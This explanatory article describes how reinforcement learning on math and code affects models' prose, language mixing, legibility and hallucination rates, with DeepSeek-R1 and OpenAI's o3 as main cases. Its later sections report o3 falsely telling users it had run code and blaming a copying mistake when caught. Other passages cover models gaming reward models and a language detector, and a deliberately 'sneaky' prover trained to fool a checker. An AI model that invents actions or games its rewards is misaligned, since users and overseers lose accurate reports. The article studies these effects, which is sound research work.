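# Losses in writing, factual reliability and calibration after reinforcement learning on math and code

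## How reasoning training works and what its rewards leave unscored

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each answer and rewarding only the correct ones. Since late 2024 AI companies have used it heavily, mainly on mathematics and code, where the program can check an answer against a known result or a set of tests. It has made models much better at such problems, but some of the resulting models also made up more facts, wrote prose that was harder to read, or were too confident in wrong answers. Researchers dispute whether such losses are inherent in training against a checker or whether developers can remove them by adding other data and rewards.

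### From predicting text to checking answers

Every such model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of writing. A base model does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 instead produced a list of further story assignments, which plausibly continued the text of the request.

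Their remedy had two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses written by hired contractors. In RLHF, contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which response a person would prefer. The language model then responds to new requests, the reward model scores the responses, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

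A reward model gives one score to the whole response, so anything that influenced the contractors' judgments can affect it, including accuracy and the contractors' own habits. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, the RLHF-trained InstructGPT models invented content about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But the contractors' instructions also favored epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it.

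RLVR keeps this setup but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the method under that name in November 2024, though others had already trained models on math in much the same way. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition math problems and instructions with checkable constraints. For a school word problem, the program extracts the final number in the response, compares it with the known answer, and returns 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nothing else in the text affects the reward, apart from a deduction for responses that don't finish. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's, but the results were noisier and worse on school math, and they advise against it.

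Side by side, the two objectives differ in a single term:

| Method | What training maximizes, on average over prompts and responses | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | a reward model's estimate of human preference |
| RLVR | v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | a verifier's verdict, right or wrong |

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the stage began. The second term is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the trained model gives it 0.9. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1, so at InstructGPT's setting of β = 0.02 the penalty for that token is about 0.02. Raising β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

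### Eight answers to one problem

RLVR usually relies on GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to turn scores into changes to the network's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same question. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and took its rewards from a learned reward model, but the calculation is the same when a verifier supplies the rewards.

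If a model answers a math problem eight times and is correct twice, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones.

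Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation also sets how strongly a question moves the model. The effect is strongest when a group's answers are evenly split between right and wrong, and a unanimous group, whether all right or all wrong, has no effect. Using measured solve rates for about 215,000 problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous.

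One of the two correct answers might be clear, with each step following from the last, while the other breaks off in mid-sentence, changes notation twice, misstates who first proved the theorem, and still reaches the right number. Both have an advantage of +1.73, which GRPO applies to every token, including the false remark about the theorem. The six wrong answers all have an advantage of −0.58, whether they admit that the result is a guess or present it as certain.

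*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that the RLVR objective without a KL penalty does not favor one correct response over another. The objective maximizes the total probability of correct responses, so any model that gives only correct responses reaches the maximum, however it divides its probability among them. A model that always wrote a garbled but correct solution would score as well as one that always wrote a lucid one. Developers later added rewards for some of these unscored qualities, including rubric rewards, in which a model grades a response against a written list of criteria.

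### Why unscored qualities change anyway

Training with a reward that ignores clarity can still change how clearly a model writes, because the same weights produce proofs, poems and admissions of ignorance. An update that makes a correct proof more likely alters all of them to some degree. These side effects can be large and beneficial. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition math problems with a verifier. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5 to 82.9, although the training prompts contained almost no programming. By contrast, some runs of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on the school math benchmark GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released version, but tended to do worse on other tests.

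The reward doesn't correct drift in qualities it doesn't score, and chance alone can start that drift. Lochab, Li and Zhang show that when one kind of correct solution is slightly more common than another, GRPO samples it more often, so it gets more of the credit and becomes more common still. In a toy version with three correct outputs that started out equally likely, training settled on one of them arbitrarily. A rare kind of solution can disappear altogether, because one with a 1% chance of appearing turns up in only about 8% of groups of eight and gets no credit in the rest. Lochab and colleagues studied the variety of solutions, but the same reasoning applies to style. Theory doesn't predict whether style will get better or worse. Training will tend to spread garbled writing if it happens to be slightly more common among correct answers, but clarity will improve without being rewarded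 directly if setting out clear steps helps a model reach the right number.

The KL penalty is the only part of the standard objective that limits drift from the reference model, and developers often set it low or remove it. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training on long chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer), dropped the penalty, reasoning that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left it out to encourage exploration. When the reference model often errs, staying close to it also preserves some of its errors. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty that applies only to the distribution among correct responses.

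Removing the penalty also has a drawback. As Lambert and colleagues lowered β, their models moved further from the starting point and their average scores across all tests typically fell, with one exception. *RL's Razor* (2025) likewise found that models forget more of their earlier skills the further they move from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. But even a strong penalty is computed only on the training prompts, so in a run on math problems it restrains how the model writes about math, and affects how it writes letters or medical advice only indirectly.

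### Three meanings of regression

Claims that reasoning training has made a model worse can mean three different things, each of which needs its own comparison.

A *loss within a run* means that a model does worse on a skill after a training stage than it did just before. Yin and colleagues first trained their small model on chat requests with a reward model, and it scored 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the quality of open-ended responses. They then continued with RLVR on math, and the score fell to 52.2. Establishing such a loss requires running the same test, under the same settings, on the model from before and after the stage. One test may not be enough, because the same model's score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2, on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark of open-ended requests.

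An average score can also hide losses on the skill that the reward covers. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's success rate on each problem rises from the start to its best level so far, and how far it has since fallen from that best. The net gain is the average rise minus the average fall. In one experiment, they collected the successful math solutions from an RLVR run of a small model and trained a fresh copy to imitate them in their original order. The average rise was 15.6 percentage points and the average fall was 7.9, so by the end the model had lost about half of what it had gained at its best on each problem. When they shuffled the same solutions, the average fall was 3.6 points. Mixing earlier successes back into the training also reduced the forgetting, an early hint that some losses within a run come from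 how developers present the data and not from the verifier.

A *loss between releases* means that a product does worse than its predecessor. For example, an assistant might make a false statement in 10% of its answers to a fixed set of questions, and its successor in 15%. This comparison shows that there is a loss, which may be all that matters to a user, but it doesn't show the cause. The company may have changed the base model, the example responses, the reward model and the instructions that accompany every request, as well as the reinforcement learning. Outsiders can usually make only this comparison, because companies seldom publish the intermediate versions needed to isolate the effect of one training stage.

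A *shortfall* means that a skill improves under verifier training, but by less than it would have under some other training. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 4.3 on AlpacaEval 2 before any further training. RLVR on math raised the score to 29.9, while training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2. The math run therefore caused no loss on this test, since it added 25.6 points, but it left a shortfall of 31.3 points. Measuring a shortfall requires two runs from the same starting model with comparable budgets, which Yin and colleagues ensured by using the same optimizer and number of prompts for both. The size of the shortfall also depends on how it is measured. When they replaced the judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the math-trained model scored 8.9 and the chat-trained model scored 21.9, which reduced the gap to 13 points.

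### The alignment tax of 2022

Side effects of this sort are older than RLVR, and the best-known early case ran in the opposite direction. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues rewarded what human readers preferred, and the losses showed up on public benchmarks with reference answers. They called this an "alignment tax", a price in other abilities for making a model follow its users' intentions. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

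| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of their remedy. At each step, they computed the usual RLHF update and added a second one, weighted by 27.8, that trained the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. Contractors liked the resulting responses about as well as before, and the model recovered most of the performance it had lost.

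The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 then scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the model with mixed-in data only 15.2. But a model with SFT alone scored 15.8, so much of the drop probably came from the imitation stage rather than reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a stronger KL penalty. On their smallest model they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, but the benchmark losses remained and the model's reward fell sharply. They concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical, which fits how the two methods differ. The penalty acted on customers' requests, while the pretraining data covered the wider range of text on which the old skills depended. Mixing in that data doubled the training time. Even with the data mixed in, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's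 to slightly below them when it was trained for twice as long.

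## Mixed languages and unreadable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025)

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a base model with nearly pure RLVR. The training used a verifier, with no example responses to imitate, no reward model and only a very small KL penalty. The model, R1-Zero, became very good at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, to keep the gains without these faults, and published scores from each stage of R1's training.

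### Training on correctness alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward came from the usual verifier, and the format reward went to responses that put their reasoning in designated tags, separate from the answer. DeepSeek used no reward model for these problems because it had found that language models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs. It also skipped SFT because it hypothesized that imitating human reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods.

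Training did little to keep the model near its starting point. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the one in *DeepSeekMath*, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Over the 10,400-step run, the penalty therefore limited how fast the model drifted more than how far.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem and took the most common one. The chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model wrote this way because it led to more right answers, although DeepSeek did not directly reward length or self-correction.

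R1-Zero's training also had side effects. DeepSeek lists poor readability, chains of thought that mixed English and Chinese, and weak performance in writing and general question answering. After its chain of thought, R1-Zero gave only the result, so a user who wanted an explanation had to look for it in the reasoning text. Unreadable reasoning matters to anyone who wants to check how a model reached its answer, while a bare or badly written answer affects every user.

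R1-Zero scored far below DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek had made from the same base model with SFT and RLHF, on tests of instruction following and open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and V3 scored 70.0. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it doesn't establish that R1-Zero got worse during its RL training.

### Correct solutions that people could not check

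DeepSeek described R1-Zero's poor readability but didn't measure it with human readers. Six months earlier, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had done so for a model of the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained the model on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

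The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. They could do this reliably with solutions from before the reinforcement learning, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a reader has the most reason to check. This loss occurred within a single training run. The starting model may have had more readability to lose than most, since the researchers had first tuned it lightly on math data that included human-written proofs and derivations.

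To remedy this, the researchers trained a much smaller model to predict whether a solution was correct, and gave the large model more reward for correct solutions that the small model rated as likely correct. Because this could encourage empty persuasion, they also prompted the large model to play a "sneaky" role, which rewarded it for wrong solutions that the small model rated as likely correct. In each round, they trained a new small model on a mix of solutions that included these deceptive ones. By the end, the large model solved many more problems than at the start, and contractors could check its helpful (non-sneaky) solutions about as well as those of the starting model.

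It still solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The result also depended on the size of the small model. One with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to follow, perhaps because a model that limited can't check the work. When the two models were the same size, performance was strong but legibility was poor. The researchers suspect that a sneaky model can more easily predict the mistakes of a reader that resembles it.

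They also suggest that developers might avoid the tax by separating the chain of thought from the explanation that readers check. The model could then reason in whatever way worked best and write up the solution afterwards. DeepSeek relied partly on such a separation to fix R1-Zero's problems.

### How DeepSeek repaired the model

DeepSeek began by collecting thousands of readable examples, which it called cold-start data. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes the process. R1-Zero generated several responses to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those that had the correct answer, didn't repeat themselves and didn't mix languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model used their rewrites as examples to produce more, and people checked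 the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated any passages in other languages into the language of the question and replaced R1-Zero's bare result with a short written solution after the reasoning.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek had a product in mind and chose examples that reason in the first person, because users find this more engaging. The company acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team also reduced the anthropomorphic language in its own descriptions after comments from peer reviewers.

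DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning with a new term in the reward, the language consistency reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

Suppose a question is in English and the chain of thought has 200 words, 120 in English and 80 in Chinese. Its language reward is 120/200, or 0.6, which DeepSeek added directly to the other rewards. Ignoring the format reward, a correct answer with this chain of thought receives 1.6, a correct answer reasoned entirely in English receives 2, and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English receives 1.

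In a group of eight answers, with one correct answer in mixed languages, one correct answer in English and six wrong answers in English, the mean reward is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. The advantage is about +2.22 for the correct English answer, +1.11 for the mixed one and −0.55 for each wrong one. With the accuracy reward alone, both correct answers would have an advantage of +1.73.

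The new language reward also gives weight to groups of answers that would otherwise have had no effect. If all eight answers are correct and seven are entirely in English, an eighth with a tenth of its words in Chinese has an advantage of about −2.65. On easy problems, the language reward can therefore determine the entire update. Because it only counts words, confused English gets the same reward as clear English, so DeepSeek had to rely on examples and filters to make the reasoning readable in other ways.

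To test how the language consistency reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, of 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Scores on the math benchmark were about the same in both runs, and scores on the coding benchmark were slightly lower with the reward. The experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps models reason, though later papers often cite it for that, because it found only a slight drop in coding scores in a model about a hundredth of R1's size. It is better evidence about what causes the mixing, because the two runs differed only in the reward.

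DeepSeek next built a much larger set of examples. It sampled solutions from the model it had just trained, kept the correct ones, and removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from V3's training data. These general examples made up 22% of the total but only about 6% of the text, because they were shorter. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set.

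Reinforcement learning in the last stage combined verifiers for reasoning problems, reward models for general requests and the language consistency reward. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out, people's reading preferences are subjective, which makes them harder to reward than math or code. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. This model scored only the text after the reasoning, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the whole response.

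DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps. When it used them for longer, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. As with the alignment tax of 2022, training on a learned reward for reader preferences damaged a skill that a program could check.

### Scores at each stage

The table follows the model through these stages, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison:

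| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start examples | First reinforcement learning stage | 800,000 examples | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 90.2 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese math olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 43.2 |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
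| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 24.9 |

DeepSeek restarted from the base model for each round of fine-tuning on examples, so the columns don't show one continuous training run. Only R1's two reinforcement learning stages allow a before-and-after comparison of the same model.

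The first reinforcement learning stage, which followed the cold start, is the more informative about verifiers. It raised the AIME score by 15 points and accuracy on obscure facts by more than 10, and left instruction following almost unchanged. AlpacaEval 2 rose by 5.7 points, while Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. So training against a verifier, with a language reward added, did little harm to chat skills the model had already learned from a few thousand examples. This suggests that R1-Zero did badly at chat mainly because its training had not taught it to chat, and less because the verifier had weakened an existing ability.

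The cold-start examples seem to have lowered scores. The model trained on them scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 12.5 points below it on SimpleQA. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the dataset. Most of the difference disappeared in later stages, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8). Making the reasoning readable may have caused some of that remaining loss, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure, and R1 is better on AIME and much better at programming contests.

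In the final stage of training, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7, while the math scores rose slightly. R1 scored higher than V3 on both chat benchmarks and only 2.8 points lower on instruction following. Training with other data and rewards had therefore removed nearly all of the shortfall and kept the gains in math.

The chat gains may be overstated, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to create the comparisons for its helpfulness reward model. R1 was therefore trained to score well with a judge much like the one that tested it. But R1 also did well in human votes. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous responses, it shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google on January 24, 2025, in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

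### Why models mix languages

DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. That explains why the model could reason in either language, but not why the mixing increased during training.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language mixing spreads because it helps the model reach correct answers. Across successive versions of a small model, switching became more frequent as RLVR went on. Among answers to the same question, those that mixed languages were correct more often, so GRPO made them more likely. Lochab and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which a common kind of solution crowds out rarer ones, except that here the style that spreads is correct more often.

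Li and colleagues also counted language switches in finished models solving 500 math problems in Chinese. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched languages in 14.8% of the problems. The version trained with SFT and RLHF switched in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, in 77.4%. On English problems, even QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6%. They call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary because the models also differ in their other training.

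Li and colleagues found that R1, which had trained with the language reward, switched languages in 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. This seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. But R1-Zero stayed in the other language for longer, so text in the wrong language made up 0.82% of its output, compared with 0.38% for R1. DeepSeek's reward depends on this proportion, not on the number of switches, so R1 was more consistent by the measure it had trained on. The test may also have understated the mixing in R1-Zero, because the models had to choose the most probable token at every step. DeepSeek avoids this setting because it makes long reasoning repetitive and its results erratic.

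Many of the switches have a clear purpose. QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero, where it is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token instead of two. It also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it switched languages completely after getting stuck, though it often failed to solve those problems anyway. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that *s1*, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning, mostly mixes languages by quoting a phrase from the question in the original language and then discussing it in English, which few readers would mind.

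Models can start mixing languages without being trained against a verifier. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning other companies' models on R1's 800,000 examples with no reinforcement learning. They measured how mixed the languages in each chain of thought were, using an entropy score that is 0 when every line is in the same language. On logic puzzles in six languages, the average score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.07 before distillation to 0.23 after it. DeepSeek had removed chains of thought with mixed languages from the examples, so the models can't simply have copied the habit. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that training on examples mostly in English and Chinese makes a model more likely to use those languages when a question is in another.

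Their other results fit this explanation. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with puzzle difficulty. They found mostly Latin-script tokens in the inner layers of the distilled Llama model as it worked on Hindi puzzles, with Hindi script appearing only in the last layers. R1 still mixed languages despite its language reward. Alibaba's later Qwen3 models also mixed languages.

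The final answers were much more consistent, and usually stayed in the language of the question even when the reasoning did not. But DeepSeek warns that R1 may both reason and respond in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### What forcing one language does to accuracy

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview solved Chinese versions of the 500 math problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination. The model seems to have switched to English by default, even on a type of problem that probably appeared mainly in Chinese in its training data.

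The researchers then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a language switch would help. Using its predictions to block some switches and force others raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 points on the examination questions, though the results varied considerably between trials. Mixing can therefore help, but the model hadn't learned to do it only when it helps. In the first experiment, blocking words may itself have disrupted the model's reasoning, which would exaggerate the benefit of mixing.

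Wang and colleagues restricted the script in which models could reason, and the effect depended on the language of the question. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, reasoning in the native script was about as accurate as unrestricted reasoning. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, it was the least accurate option. Forcing the models to reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model.

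Requiring the models to reason in English therefore lowers accuracy very little, since they rarely use another language anyway, but a Hindi speaker who wants to follow the reasoning may have to accept many more wrong answers. This difference comes largely from what the models learned before any reinforcement learning, so a language reward can make the reasoning readable in Hindi but can't teach the models to reason as well in Hindi as in English.

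Some developers have continued to use language rewards for this purpose, but models have learned to score well on the cruder ones while still mixing languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a method that uses a language detector to give the whole response a yes-or-no score. The researchers combined this score with a second reward, from a stronger model that judged the quality of the reasoning. The trained model often kept reasoning in fragments of English and Chinese, with enough words in the required language to pass the detector. DeepSeek's proportional reward is harder to evade this way because every foreign word lowers it.

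### Illegible text and faulty hosting

A chain of thought can be in one language and still make no sense. When the answer is good, users may not care. But Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that other models increasingly rely on this text, either to monitor the model that wrote it or to learn from it through distillation.

The best-known evidence of nonsensical reasoning in R1 came from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by a researcher who writes as Jozdien. He asked R1 each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without the usual answer choices, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade how illegible the reasoning was. The average grade was 4.3, and many responses contained complete gibberish.

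Much of that gibberish seems to have come from the company that was running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and Jozdien's requests had gone to one called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with another host, Novita:

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses graded 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
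| Responses graded 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1 answered more accurately on Novita, where its output was more legible, than on Targon, especially on the questions where Targon's output was least legible. For questions with an average illegibility grade of 7 or higher, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The more legible version should have done worse if the strange text had been an efficient private notation. Nostalgebraist concludes that Targon was probably running a damaged version of R1. He couldn't compare either host with DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offered the model.

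Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its claims. He maintains that illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more, and he thinks his results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host. The episode also matters for other studies of R1, such as the one by Li and colleagues, who reached DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, the service that had passed Jozdien's requests to Targon.

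A careless host is a less likely explanation for unreadable reasoning in o3, because OpenAI runs that reasoning model itself. A commenter on the essay *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes a phrase from o3's reasoning, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that o3 learned to write this way for efficiency, since repeating a word saves nothing, and guesses from this fragment that its style slowly drifted because no reward favored humanlike writing.

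## Hallucination rates from o3 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on April 16, 2025, and published a system card, a report on the models' safety tests. On one of these tests, o3 gave false answers about twice as often as the earlier reasoning model o1. OpenAI had trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so the result raised the question of whether that training had made o3 less truthful.

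### Did o3 just answer more questions?

The test, PersonQA, has questions on publicly available facts about people. The figures in the first two rows below come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), and those in the other two rows are calculated from them.

| PersonQA | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 36% | 47% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 48% | 16% |
| Questions answered | 92% | 84% | 63% |
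| Share of those answers that were false | 36% | 57% | 25% |

The arithmetic assumes that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions, and that the model declined the rest. OpenAI doesn't confirm this, and describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But if both figures were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100% for every model, and they don't. If only the hallucination rate were a share of attempted answers, the last row would repeat the second, and o3's answers would be false twice as often as o1's.

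OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more that are right and more that are wrong. o3 answered 92% of the questions. If its answers had been as reliable as o1's, it would have given false answers to about 23% of the questions. Answering more questions therefore explains about 7 of the 17 extra percentage points. The other 10 come from o3's answers being false more often than o1's.

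That higher share doesn't prove that o3 knew less. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If the two models did equally well on the questions o1 answered, o3 got about 41% of its additional answers right. That poor result would be unsurprising, since o1 had presumably declined the questions it was least sure of. In that case, o3 was less cautious than o1 but knew no less. But the published totals are equally consistent with o3 doing worse on some questions that o1 had answered correctly. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

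Comparing o1 with o3 can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because both had reasoning training and they may differ in size, training data and how readily they decline to answer. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor result to its small size, saying that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

Two chat models without reasoning training make the pattern harder to interpret. The news article *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) cites an earlier system card in which the PersonQA hallucination rates were 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o was almost as bad as o3. But o1 hallucinated less than both chat models, which would be hard to explain if reasoning training always caused more false answers.

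The article also reports a test in which models summarize about 1,000 public documents. GPT-4o added false content to 1.5% of its summaries, GPT-4.5 to 1.2%, and the reasoning model o3-mini to 0.8%. This test gives the model the facts, whereas PersonQA tests what it remembers and whether it admits to not remembering, so a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA and doubted that the increase deserved dozens of headlines.

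### Invented actions

While PersonQA covers false statements about people, the research lab Transluce looked at o3's false statements about itself. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, describes conversations in which o3 couldn't run code but told users that it had. In one, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number that it claimed to have tested for primality. When the user found that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

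The researchers held some of these conversations themselves and used another language model to conduct many more, then searched the transcripts for false claims about tools. OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than its chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because the researchers were trying to provoke these claims, their results don't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

Transluce proposed several causes without testing them. Some could affect any language model, such as human raters' preference for confident answers that agree with their views. Others are specific to reasoning models. A reward for correct final answers gives a model no incentive to admit that it can't solve a problem. If developers train a model with a code tool and then deploy it without one, it may keep reporting results from the tool.

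The last proposed cause, which has little to do with rewards, is that OpenAI's system discarded the chain of thought after each turn. When a user asked how o3 had arrived at an earlier answer, the model no longer had access to its reasoning, so it could either say so or make something up. A developer could fix this by keeping the reasoning, without changing the training.

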